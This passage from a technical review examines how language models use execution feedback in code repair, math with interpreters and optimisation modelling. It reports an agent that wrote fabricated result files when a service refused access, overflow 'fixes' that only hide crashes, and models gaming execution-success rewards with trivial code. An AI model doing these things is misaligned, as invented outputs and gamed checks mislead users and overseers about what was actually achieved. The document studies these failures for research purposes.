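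### Repairs that remove only the symptom

The same fault can produce an error message in one programming language and not in another. In debug mode, which these tests used, Rust stops the program when a calculation gives a number too large for its type (an overflow). C, C++ and Java normally continue with a wrong number. Overflows accounted for 44.0% of the runtime errors in Rust and between 3.8% and 5.4% in the other three languages. Nogueira and colleagues infer that many programs in those three languages contain overflows that go unnoticed.

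A model can easily remove a multiplication overflow crash in Rust by switching to a version of multiplication that wraps around when the result is too large. The number is still wrong, but a loop that stops once the code runs without an error would accept the change.

An agent that works with outside services can go further and invent the result. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check the file with tests. In one condition the service refused access. The agent could not get the data, so the right response was to tell the user, and any result file it wrote had to be made up. The agent attempted six such tasks with each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

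Normally the refusal appears only in the output of the failed call. In this set-up, the agent wrote a file of invented results in 2 of 6 runs with the smaller model and 3 of 6 with the larger. It requested data from the service an average of 7.7 and 3.8 times, respectively. Woo and colleagues then switched on a recovery layer, software that adds a message in the user's role. The message contains the failed call, its error, a statement that neither a retry nor different arguments can solve the problem, and an instruction to tell the user what happened. With the layer on, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs after a single request and wrote no result files.

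Twelve runs on six tasks are too few to give a reliable rate. The layer also changed the error's position and the wording, so an explicit instruction to tell the user could explain the improvement even if position had no effect.

Larger experiments in the same paper keep the note's wording constant and mainly measure the model's next action after an artificial error. When the error was impossible to fix, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 2% of cases if the software deleted the failed call and attached the note to the user's earlier message. It stopped in 100% if the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, and in 95% with the ordinary error output and no note. The difference between the two positions came almost entirely from this model and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the other models, the share of correct next actions differed by 0.2 percentage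 points or less.

The position of the error message also affected whether models corrected errors that they could fix. In some of the artificial cases, the message named the value that the model had to change. Five of the six models in the first experiment corrected the call in only 2% to 80% of cases when the error stayed in the tool output, but almost every time when the software moved it to a note in the user's message. That change also deleted the failed call, so the lower rates may have come from the anchoring that Verma found in code repair.

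### Feedback that helps with wrong answers

The low repair rates for wrong answers could mean that test results contain too little information, or that models make poor use of it. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) found early evidence for the second possibility in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They had models explain why a program had failed its tests and then rewrite it, and compared this with generating the same number of new programs. The gains from repair were often modest, varied between sets of problems and sometimes vanished. But GPT-4 repaired about 1.6 times as many programs when human programmers wrote the explanations, so it could fix many bugs that it had failed to diagnose itself.

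A year later, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models to make better use of test results. In their method, RLEF, a model attempts a competition problem up to three times and sees the results of the visible tests between attempts. Its reward also depends on held-out tests, so it can't earn the reward just by copying expected values from the visible tests. They report that their trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models used the feedback effectively over several attempts and needed far fewer samples than earlier systems.

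Stronger models can use test results without such training. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) 15 hard coding tasks. Many of its failed programs mishandled an edge case, such as the order of software version numbers. After a failure, the model received the test's input, the expected value and the value its program had returned. With this feedback it eventually solved all 15 tasks in each of three repetitions, up from 66.7% on the first attempt. When Li and Shi instead sampled independent programs within the same token budget and used the grading tests to pick the best one, the model solved 86.7%.

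These results differ sharply from McAndrews's fix rates of 4% to 24% for wrong answers on HumanEval. Sonnet 4 is far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter model, and it saw the value its program had returned. But the advantage over independent attempts is only two tasks, and the tests that supplied the feedback also graded the final program.

To find out which part of the feedback mattered, Li and Shi kept the tasks and the model the same and changed only what the reviewer saw:

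| What the reviewer saw | Effect |
|---|---|
| The code alone | The baseline |
| The code and the output of a linter, which checks code without running it | No better than the code alone |
| The code and the traceback of a failed test | A modestly higher pass rate, at about 2.5 times lower cost |

The linter found nothing useful because the faults appeared only when the code ran. With the traceback, the pass rate was higher and the loop needed fewer iterations, an average of 1.53 compared with 2.07. Li and Shi are cautious about the higher pass rate because it comes from a single run of the experiment. The drop in iterations is clearer, and they attribute it to the failed test, from which the reviewer can see what to fix.

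They conclude that, in general, feedback helps only with faults its source can observe. A parallel experiment on presentation slides suggests that feedback from a source that can't observe the fault may do harm. A reviewer that looked at screenshots, which cut off anything beyond the edge of the slide, left the slides with more layout faults than before. A reviewer that received the measured position of every element removed 73% of the layout faults.

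Some faults appear only when a run is interrupted, so ordinary runs and tests don't reveal them. Suppose a function refunds an order by adding credit to the customer's account and then marking the order as refunded. If the server restarts between the two steps, the customer may already have the credit while the order is still marked as paid. If an operator then runs the job again, the customer gets the money twice.

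Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, looked for such faults by deliberately crashing model-written programs just before each write to a database or file and each email, and then running them again. They took 265 unsafe programs and asked ten models to repair each one with three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Generic | The program must survive a crash at any point, and testing found that it does not |
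| Static | The same, plus what a simple check of the code found, such as a save inside a loop |
| Runtime | The same, plus the crash scenario that failed |

A repair counted only if the program worked and passed every crash scenario, and each model got a second attempt at failed repairs. Strong models repaired nearly all of the unsafe programs. All three kinds of feedback stated a requirement that the original prompt had left out, so stating it may have helped as much as the evidence of a crash. Every model also wrote safer code from the start when the original prompt asked for crash safety.

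As with overflow in Rust, the environment affected what the crash tests could reveal. Python's standard database library normally groups changes into a transaction, which the database undoes if the program crashes before completing it. Under autocommit, another common setting, the database saves each change immediately. Of the database programs that survived every crash in the normal setting, 54% left half-finished changes under autocommit. Feedback from crash tests in the normal setting alone would not have revealed this problem.

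Mahmud and colleagues also tried stating in the original prompt that the database used autocommit. The share of unsafe programs fell by 30 percentage points among the four models they reached through an API, which were mostly larger and newer. The six coding models they ran on their own hardware wrote the same kind of code as before.

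## Mathematics with a code interpreter: code that runs and answers that are wrong

In mathematics, a model can use code for just part of the work, whereas in the tasks so far the program was usually the answer. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reason in ordinary language and write a short piece of Python when a calculation comes up. An interpreter runs the snippet and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. It may write several snippets before it gives a final answer.

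One of their examples asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117*i*)*z* + (96 + 144*i*)/*z*, where *z* is a complex number with absolute value 4. The model works out in text that the real part is 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, where θ is the angle of *z*, and that its maximum is √(324² + 432²). It uses code only to calculate this root, which is 540, the right answer. If the snippet had crashed, the model could still have calculated the root by hand. If the model had made a sign error in the algebra and got 504 instead of 432, the snippet would have run without error and returned about 599.2.

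The identity that connects execution success and accuracy therefore needs a second term, for right answers with failed code:

P(right) = P(all code runs) × P(right given that all code runs) + P(some code fails) × P(right given that some code fails)

### Clean runs in 960 competition answers

Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, whether or not the code ran. The trained model then answered 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. It answered each problem 16 times. Of the 960 responses, 345 were right and 615 were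 wrong.

All the code ran in 60.6% of the correct responses and 36.0% of the incorrect ones. The table below gives the share of responses that were correct among those where all the code ran. Its counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| What happened to the code | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| Some failed, but the last snippet ran | 17 | 26 | 40% |
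| The last snippet failed | 119 | 368 | 24% |
| All responses | 345 | 615 | 36% |

Across both kinds of failure, 26% of the responses with failed code were right. A clean run raises the probability of a right answer from 36% to 49%, but about half of the clean runs still ended in a wrong answer. In 119 of the 345 right responses, the last snippet failed. The model may have worked out these answers in its text or taken them from an earlier snippet that ran.

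These rates come from one model on problems that were hard for it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its models with 4 and 30 billion parameters solved 96.7% and 99.2% of the 2025 AIME with a code interpreter, while the model from Bai and colleagues averaged 29.2%. At 99.2%, there are hardly any wrong answers left, whether or not the code ran without errors.

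### Whether code that runs misleads the model

Bai and colleagues also draw a causal conclusion, writing that 36.0% of the wrong responses "stem specifically from this type of error", meaning code that runs but has faulty logic. The figure shows only that these responses contained both code that ran and a wrong answer. In the sign-error example, the mistake is already in the algebra, so a calculation by hand would also give 599.2. The code would be the cause only if the model got the answer right without it. In general, the interpreter helped, and the trained model performed considerably worse when it had to reason in text alone.

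They add that code may be more likely to mislead the model when it runs than when it fails. Their counts don't support this, because responses whose code ran without errors were right almost twice as often as the others. That difference doesn't prove that error-free runs improve answers, since hard problems could cause both crashes and wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers an easy and a hard problem 100 times each, and whether the code runs makes no difference to the answer:

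| | Code ran | Of these, right | Code failed | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Hard problem | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Both | 80 | 50 (63%) | 120 | 40 (33%) |

Clean runs look far better than failed ones in the combined figures, although running cleanly made no difference on either problem. Each AIME problem has 16 responses, so one could compare clean and failed runs on the same problem, but the published table combines all 60 problems.

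The wrong responses also contained more snippets, an average of 2.11 compared with 1.47, and so had more chances to fail. This doesn't explain the association, because the gap is similar for the last snippet alone, which ran in 65.5% of the right responses and 40.2% of the wrong ones.

Bai and colleagues base their conclusion partly on a proposed mechanism, in which the model accepts output from a clean run because it looks valid and stops checking, while an error message makes it reconsider its code and perhaps its reasoning. The table offers little support for the claim about error messages. Of the roughly 530 responses with a failure, only about 43 ended with a snippet that ran, and 17 of those were right.

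In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a Qwen model had to count patterns, treating rotations and reflections of a pattern as the same. The standard method, Burnside's lemma, adds up how many patterns each symmetry leaves unchanged and divides by the number of symmetries. The model did this in text and got 2420/32 = 75.625, which had to be wrong because a count is a whole number. It then ran one snippet that contained the same wrong assumptions but used integer division, which drops the fraction. The snippet returned 75, and the model gave this as its answer instead of the correct 88.

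The code removed the evidence of the counting error, though it didn't introduce the error. If the code had crashed at that point, the model would have been left with 75.625.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wrong output can replace a right answer. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code interpreter, then altered every number the interpreter printed, multiplying or dividing it by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversing the sign in half of the problems. The models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of cases. The rate was 33.5% on problems that a model had solved without the interpreter, so the wrong output often replaced an answer the model could find by itself. The overall rate ranged from 4.9% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. On more realistic word problems, it averaged 21.5%.

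This is better evidence than the AIME table that a clean run can cause a wrong answer, because the researchers changed the output and kept the problems the same. But it doesn't show that models stop checking after a clean run, since nearly every model called the interpreter more often when the outputs were wrong. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available, mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of the runs in which they gave the altered number. In most of those runs, they had also written down the correct value. Telling models to verify conflicting outputs with further calls lowered the rate from 40.2% to 30.4% in the six models Yang and colleagues tested, and accuracy with correct outputs stayed at almost 100%.

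Unlike an ordinary silent error, the error in the experiment came from the interpreter, so a model that reread its code would have found nothing wrong. In the AIME responses the interpreter worked properly, and any fault was in the model's code or reasoning, where rereading could in principle reveal it.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) also reports a link between checking and accuracy. Stronger models more often checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts. After training on examples of this behaviour, two of three models became more accurate and the third became less accurate.

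### Execution success during training

Execution success and mathematical ability can diverge during training. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the share of code that ran rose for the first 100 training steps and then fell steadily, while accuracy continued to improve. The fall was more pronounced when the model could run four snippets per response instead of two.

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained the same base model and a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of code that ran kept rising along with accuracy. Both teams used the same reward of 1 or −1 for the answer, so the reward doesn't explain the difference.

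The number of permitted runs might explain the difference. Li, Zou and Liu normally allowed one run per response, so the model could not run a second snippet to repair the first. When several runs are allowed, a model whose first snippet crashes and whose corrected snippet runs has a success rate of only 50%, even though the repair worked. Bai and colleagues also suggest that more frequent revision caused the fall in success rate. However, when a response from their final model included a failure, the last snippet rarely ran, so many of the revisions must have failed too.

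The two curves may also cover different periods. Li, Zou and Liu describe how often the model used code over the first 100 steps. If their execution-success curve spans the same steps, it covers only the phase in which Bai and colleagues also saw a rise.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report a third pattern in *CoRT*. They trained two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and allowed up to 15 runs per response. For one model, the share of code that ran stayed at around 78% throughout training, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30.6% to 43.1%. Accuracy has therefore improved whether execution success rose, fell or stayed level, so execution success alone is a poor measure of progress.

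### Rewards for code that runs

Right responses contain clean code more often than wrong ones, so it may seem sensible to reward clean code during training. In one experiment, Li, Zou and Liu subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any response that contained failing code:

| | Code runs | Code fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1.5 |

They tried this only on the smaller model, and its accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the penalty pushes the model towards overly simple code, which rarely fails but does less to solve the problem. This is plausible, because a snippet that only prints a number the model has already worked out avoids the penalty, as does a response with no code.

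Li, Tang and colleagues used a milder rule to stop their models from repeating failed code without end. Their reward was

*R* = *R*ₐ + ω*R*꜀

where *R*ₐ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R*꜀ is −1 if every snippet fails and 0 otherwise. The weight ω sets the size of the penalty. With ω = 0.1, the best accuracy on the 2024 AIME during training was 43.1% for one model, compared with 37.9% without the penalty, and 41.0% for the other, compared with 38.3%.

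These gains are uncertain. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 5.2 points is about one and a half problems and 2.7 points is less than one. The figures are also the highest scores reached during each training run, which favors results that were high by chance.

The evidence against a larger weight is weaker still. Li, Tang and colleagues write that a weight of 0.5 reduced performance, but they tested it on a model with different earlier training. Its accuracy jumped to 41.4% at step 60 and then fell sharply. They interpret this as a sign of instability, but the different starting model could also be the cause.

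*ToRL* and *CoRT* set their penalties on different reward scales. In *ToRL*, a right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so a penalty of 0.5 is 25% of the difference. In *CoRT*, the difference is 1, and the two penalties are 10% and 50% of it.

Both teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which limits the effect of choosing a small weight. GRPO samples several responses to the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses are all wrong and the code fails in two of them. With the *CoRT* reward and ω = 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The scores are the same with ω = 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

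When none of the sampled responses to a problem is right, even a tiny penalty therefore pushes the model strongly towards code that runs, whatever the code calculates. This can happen often. Li, Tang and colleagues trained on problems with a success rate of one in eight and sampled eight responses to each. At that rate, about a third of these groups of eight would contain no right answer.

The weight does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. In a group of four responses, with one right and one wrong answer with clean code and one of each with failed code, the right answer with failed code scores 0.90 when ω is 0.1 but 0.45 when ω is 0.5. With a large penalty, training therefore reinforces such answers less, although they made up more than a third of all right answers in the AIME responses.

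### Other ways to use the signal

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, are more optimistic and call successful execution a strong predictor of a right answer. They reward whole solutions based only on whether the answer is right. When a snippet fails, they return to a point in the reasoning shortly before it, have the model continue from there several times, and reward the continuations whose code runs. This additional training raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 77.7% to 78.5% for one with 8 billion. The gains are small, and some may come from the extra training rather than the reward. Chang and colleagues had also removed trivial code from the initial training examples, which may have made the models less likely to write overly simple code.

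Using execution success to choose between finished solutions produced larger gains. This method sampled eight solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest share of working code.

| Method | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 59.7% | 78.5% |
| One solution, with retries after failed code | 61.2% | 79.8% |
| Most common answer of eight | 62.9% | 82.4% |
| Highest share of working code of eight | 63.3% | 83.2% |

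Choosing answers by execution did about as well as choosing the most common answer. This fits the AIME table, in which clean responses were right more often than the rest. Execution was still a useful signal even though the models had already been trained with rewards for code that runs.

Other methods reward the share of code that runs. *Tool-R1* (2025) adds one bonus for the proportion of snippets that parse and another for execution success. A model could raise such a share by adding trivial code. If one of two snippets fails, adding eight that each print a number raises the share that runs from 50% to 90%. *CodeDance* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images with code, instead subtracts 0.5 for each failed run. Extra snippets can't cancel that penalty, but a model can still avoid it by writing simpler code.

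Cheng et al. (2026) and Payoungkhamdee et al. (2026) rewarded only the final answer. Cheng et al. decided against a bonus for using the interpreter because its weight is hard to set and a model might learn to collect the bonus without solving more problems. Instead, they used very difficult problems to encourage the model to write code.

Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, kept a reward for running code but made it depend on whether the final answer is right. Their method divides a problem into parts, each with its own Python function and hidden tests. Code that runs earns at most 0.5 if the final answer is right and at most 0.125 if it is wrong. The total reward is at least 1.60 for a right answer in the required format and at most 1.45 for a wrong one. They did not test the reward for running code separately,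 so its contribution is unknown.

They illustrate the need for further checks with a problem that asks for the probability that the greatest common divisor of *n*ⁿ + 50 and *n* + 1 is 1, for a random whole number *n*. The calculation differs for even and odd *n*. A program that uses the odd case for both runs without errors and gives 6/7, or about 0.857, but the right answer is 265/357, or about 0.742. The program's output matches the answer in the text, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the mistake. Testing an even value does. For *n* = 2, the two numbers are 54 and 3, whose greatest common divisor is 3, but the faulty calculation gives 1.

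Liu and Xie trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model first on worked examples and then with their reward. For comparison, they included a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that had neither kind of training. All were tested on the same 400 problems.

| Model | Execution success | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, after worked examples | 86.00% | 43.25% |
| 27B, without this training | 54.75% | 52.50% |

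The worked examples had taught the smaller model to write functions in the required form, which probably explains much of its lead in execution success. The larger model still solved more of the problems, so ranking the models by execution success would put them in the wrong order. After training with the full reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose to 67.50%.

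## Optimisation models that solve cleanly but describe the wrong problem

In the mathematics experiments, code usually handled one calculation within a longer argument. In planning problems, such as how much of each product a company should make or how much stock it should order each week, the program passes the whole problem to a solver, and the solver's output is the answer. The language model translates the problem description into a formulation, which consists of variables (the quantities to choose), an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise) and constraints (the limits a plan must respect). A solver such as Gurobi then searches for the best plan that meets the constraints.

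The solver also returns a status. "Infeasible" means that no plan meets all the constraints, and "unbounded" means that the objective can improve without end, often because a limit is missing. "Optimal" means the solver has proved that no plan the formulation allows is better than the one returned, which is a stronger guarantee than a run without errors. But the proof covers only the formulation, because the solver has no access to the description behind it.

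### A factory plan with a missing limit

Suppose a factory earns 40 for each unit of one product and 30 for each unit of another. The first takes two machine hours per unit and the second takes one, and both take one hour of labour. The factory has 100 machine hours and 80 hours of labour, and customers will buy at most 30 units of the first product. With *x* and *y* as the two quantities, the formulation is:

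Maximise 40*x* + 30*y*, subject to

- 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 (machine hours)
- *x* + *y* ≤ 80 (labour)
- *x* ≤ 30 (demand)
- *x*, *y* ≥ 0

The best plan is *x* = 20 and *y* = 60, which earns 2,600. It uses all the machine hours and labour, so these two constraints bind. The demand cap does not bind, because the plan makes only 20 of the 30 units customers would buy.

The table shows what happens if the language model forgets a constraint. The solver's status is "optimal" in every case.

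| Formulation | Optimum with 100 machine hours | Optimum with 130 machine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,600 (*x* = 20, *y* = 60) | 2,700 (*x* = 30, *y* = 50) |
| No labour limit | 3,000 (*x* = 0, *y* = 100) | 3,900 (*x* = 0, *y* = 130) |
| No demand cap | 2,600 (*x* = 20, *y* = 60) | 2,900 (*x* = 50, *y* = 30) |

Without the labour limit, the plan needs 100 hours of labour, but the factory has only 80. A grader with the reference answer of 2,600 would catch this. It would accept the formulation without the demand cap, because that formulation gives the right value and the right plan. Leaving out the demand cap has no effect until the factory has more than 110 machine hours. With 130, the faulty formulation predicts earnings of 2,900 from a plan that makes 50 units of the first product. Customers buy only 30 of them, and if the other 20 are worthless, the plan earns 2,100, which is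 600 less than the best plan earns.

### How often "optimal" is wrong

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 190 inventory problems, which ask how much of several products to order and when, given limits such as shelf life, storage and supply. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs returned a feasible plan for 173 problems (91.1%), but only one (0.5%) had the right optimal value. Claude Opus 4.6's programs returned 137 plans, of which 43 were right. A value counted as right if it was within 0.01% of the reference. Loosening this to 1% raised DeepSeek's score only from 0.5% to 3.7%.

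These problems combine many interacting constraints, and the gap is smaller on simpler ones. On 203 problems from MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark with shorter descriptions, 93.6% of DeepSeek's programs returned a feasible plan and 60.1% of all its programs were right. Claude's figures were 94.1% and 70.4%. The silent error rate, the share of feasible plans that were wrong, was therefore about 36% for DeepSeek and 25% for Claude.

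The 0.5% figure, often described as the share of correct formulations, is based only on comparing optimal values. Lian and colleagues define a correct formulation as one whose constraints and objective match the description, but their score does not check for this. The factory formulation without a demand cap would count as correct, so the score can be too high.

It can also be too harsh. The paper's sample prompt includes an instruction to divide each product's output among five locations in fixed shares, whereas the reference formulation lets the solver choose the quantity for each location. The two should give the same result when storage is plentiful, but the free choice can do better when one location fills up before the others. If the other prompts include the same instruction, a formulation that follows it exactly would be marked wrong in those cases. This would fit the finding that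 no model solved any problem in two groups of scenarios, most of which tighten storage. It would not explain why DeepSeek solved only 5% of the basic problems, when Claude eventually solved 95% of them.

An ordinary repair loop can't fix a model that describes the wrong problem, because the solver raises no error. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) attributes 21–31% of failures in this kind of work to pure coding errors, which are the failures that error messages can address.

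### How a formulation comes to allow the wrong plans

A missing constraint makes the feasible set, the set of all plans that meet the formulation's constraints, too large. In the inventory problems, a less obvious example than the labour limit is the constraint that the shops have no old stock in the first week. If the language model leaves this out, the solver can use any amount of free stock, and the total cost falls to about zero. Another common mistake is to reverse a relationship. In pilot experiments by Lian and colleagues, four leading models got the direction of product substitution wrong about 35% of the time, so that the basic product could replace the premium one instead of the other way round.

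An added constraint can make the feasible set too small. Suppose the language model adds *y* ≤ 50 to speed up the search, on the assumption that the factory will never need more than 50 units of the second product. The solver now returns an optimum of 2,500 at *x* = 25 and *y* = 50. This plan respects every limit in the description, so checking it against those limits would not reveal that a better plan exists.

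Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* that language models introduce such errors when a prompt asks for efficiency. They tested three models on 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling and packing, with 4,577 sets of data. In one condition, the model wrote a Python program that passed its formulation to OR-Tools, an open-source solver. One prompt asked only for a correct program, while another also suggested techniques such as tightening bounds and adding constraints already implied by the existing ones. A verifier checked whether each returned solution met the constraints and, where relevant, whether it was optimal.

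| Model | Right, plain prompt | Right, efficiency prompt | Silent error rate, plain prompt | Silent error rate, efficiency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.9% | 36.5% | 16.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.2% | 71.1% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6% | 72.2% | 12.2% | 11.3% |

For DeepSeek, the efficiency prompt doubled the silent error rate, even though slightly more of its programs returned a solution. The two stronger models hardly changed. The median speed-up was only 3% to 12% across all conditions, so the prompt added risk for little benefit. Wang and colleagues traced the errors partly to bounds that the model had not verified. When the model had to write the whole search in plain Python, it sometimes replaced a complete search with an approximate one.

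The models could revise each program up to four times, but the revisions often preserved the mistakes. The loop checked that the program ran, that its output had the right format and that it finished a harder case within a time limit, but not that the solution was right. An unjustified bound can help a program finish in time, because it leaves fewer plans to search.

### Why a matching answer is weak evidence

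Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, found that coincidences like the one in the demand cap example are common. They started with 326 correct formulations of short word problems and planted one error at a time. Of the 5,545 faulty versions, 1,321 (23.8%) still gave the right optimal value. The share was 42% when the error was a missing constraint, since many constraints don't bind.

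This also happens without planted errors. Li and Hai started with 562 formulations by a small Qwen model that had the right optimal value. They examined the 155 that looked suspicious and found that about 36 misrepresented the problem, some with invented constraints or constraints in the wrong direction. At least 6% of the 562 were therefore wrong, and the true share may be higher because nobody examined the other 407. Peran and colleagues cite a case in which a language model matched the optimal value with only half of the required constraints.

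One alternative is to compare the formulations themselves, which *ORGEval* (2025) does by representing each one as a graph. Each variable and each constraint is a node, and a line joins a variable to every constraint it appears in. Two formulations match if relabelling the nodes turns one graph into the other. The missing demand cap would show up as a missing node. However, the method needs a human expert's formulation to compare against, and a new problem doesn't have one.

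Graph comparison can also reject a formulation that is right. Adding *x* ≤ 50 to the factory problem changes nothing, since the machine hours already imply it, but it adds a node to the graph. Some equivalent formulations don't even share their variables. The factory problem has a second form, its dual, which looks for the lowest total value of the factory's resources:

Minimise 100*u* + 80*v* + 30*w*, subject to 2*u* + *v* + *w* ≥ 40, *u* + *v* ≥ 30 and *u*, *v*, *w* ≥ 0

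Here *u*, *v* and *w* are the values of one more machine hour, one more hour of labour and one more unit of demand. The solution is *u* = 10, *v* = 20 and *w* = 0, which again gives a total of 2,600. Experts use this dual form in practice. In a production problem from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Right Answers, Costly Models*, the expert solved the dual, while GPT-5.5 wrote the direct form, which reached the same value but took about 236 times as much solver time. The two forms have different variables and different feasible sets, so comparing their structure would lead to one of them being marked wrong.

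*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares feasible sets instead of graphs. Many systems have the language model write the formulation as mathematics first and then as code. ORSMT passes both versions to a logic solver, which searches for a plan that one allows and the other forbids. If the mathematics contains the demand cap and the code doesn't, the search could return *x* = 40, *y* = 0. If no such plan exists, the feasible sets are the same. Redundant constraints and auxiliary variables don't affect the result. The method covers only linear formulations.

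Agreement between the mathematics and the code doesn't show that either is right, because both can omit the same requirement. ORSMT's repairs raised the share of outputs in which the two matched from 43.2% to 88.2%, while the share that both matched and had the right answer rose from 25.2% to 40.2%. More than half of the matching outputs were therefore wrong after the repairs, compared with about 42% before. ORSMT can also check a formulation against individual requirements from the description, but those requirements must first be translated into logic.

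### Checking by perturbation

ReLoop tries to detect missing constraints without a reference answer. The language model lists up to ten constraints that the problem description calls for and identifies the number that sets each limit. Software then changes one of these numbers drastically, solves the problem again and compares the two optimal values. If the formulation contains the constraint, the optimal value should change.

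The software multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a minimum requirement by 100 and any other limit by 0.01. If the optimum changes by less than 5%, it treats the constraint as missing and prompts the language model for a repair. A change between 5% and 30% counts as uncertain and triggers no action. A larger change, or an infeasible problem, counts as evidence that the constraint is present. The software applies the same procedure to costs and prices to find terms missing from the objective.

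The changes have to be drastic because a small one may not reach the point where a constraint binds. Lowering the factory's demand cap from 30 to 25 leaves the optimum at 2,600 even in the correct formulation, because the best plan makes only 20 units. Lowering it to 10 gives 2,500, but this is a fall of only 3.8%, so ReLoop would still treat the cap as missing. The table applies ReLoop's own factors:

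| Limit tested | New limit | Optimum if the constraint is present | Optimum if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, 80 | 0.08 | 3.2, so it passes | 3,000, unchanged, so ReLoop flags it |
| Demand cap, 30, labelled a capacity | 0.03 | 2,400.3, down 7.7%, so uncertain | 2,600, unchanged, so ReLoop flags it |
| Demand cap, 30, labelled a requirement | 3,000 | 2,600, unchanged, so ReLoop flags it | 2,600, unchanged, so ReLoop flags it |

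The test works well for labour, but whether it works for the demand cap depends on how the language model labels the constraint. ReLoop's category for minimum requirements is called "demand", so the language model could easily put a cap on demand there. The software would then raise the cap instead of lowering it, and the correct formulation would fail the test along with the faulty one.

To prevent harmful repairs, ReLoop discards any repair that changes the optimum by more than 4%. Restoring the factory's labour limit lowers the optimum from 3,000 to 2,600, a change of 13.3%. According to the published procedure, ReLoop would therefore detect the missing limit, repair it correctly and then discard the repair.

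### What perturbation contributed

ReLoop raised Claude's score on the inventory problems from 22.6% to 31.1%. The experiments by Lian and colleagues show that perturbation does not explain this gain, although Peran and colleagues say it does. ReLoop also includes a structured prompt, which has the language model analyse the problem and write out the mathematics before the code, and a repair loop for crashes and for infeasible or unbounded problems. For an infeasible problem, the solver gives the language model a minimal set of conflicting constraints to fix. The table shows the results as each part is added, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

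| Method | DeepSeek: plans returned, of 190 | DeepSeek: right | Claude: plans returned, of 190 | Claude: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 173 | 1 | 137 | 43 |
| Plus structured prompt | 101 | 7 | 178 | 59 |
| Plus repair loop | 185 | 11 | 189 | 59 |
| Plus perturbation | 185 | 11 | 190 | 59 |

Claude's entire gain came from the structured prompt, and perturbation added no right answers for either model. With the structured prompt, DeepSeek's programs returned far fewer plans but more right answers. The repair loop then added 84 plans but only four right answers. Claude's silent error rate was 69% with the direct prompt and still 69% with all of ReLoop.

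Perturbation did help on MAMO-ComplexLP, where it raised Claude's score from 75.4% to 79.8% by correcting 11 answers and making two correct ones wrong. DeepSeek gained four correct answers and lost none. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and those on the inventory problems to the type of error. In the simpler problems, a formulation is often right apart from one missing constraint or cost. In the inventory problems, Claude often set up the whole problem differently, and a formulation like that can respond plausibly to every change.

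The 4% limit may also have reduced the gains. If the software follows the published procedure, no successful repair can have moved the optimum by more than 4%. Larger errors, like the missing labour limit, would have remained even when the test found them.

Zhang and colleagues compared ReLoop with their own method, ORSMT, on 1,905 outputs whose mathematics and code disagreed. After repair, 44.8% of the outputs from ReLoop and 50.9% of those from ORSMT were correct and had code that matched the mathematics. This measure favours ORSMT because ORSMT checks directly for that match, which ReLoop was not designed to do.

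### Constraints that do not bind

ReLoop's test assumes that the constraint affects the optimum, but many constraints in a correct formulation don't. Suppose the factory's warehouse has room for a million units. Multiplying this by 0.001 leaves room for 1,000, which is still far more than the factory can make. The optimum doesn't change, so ReLoop flags the constraint even though it is in the model and correct.

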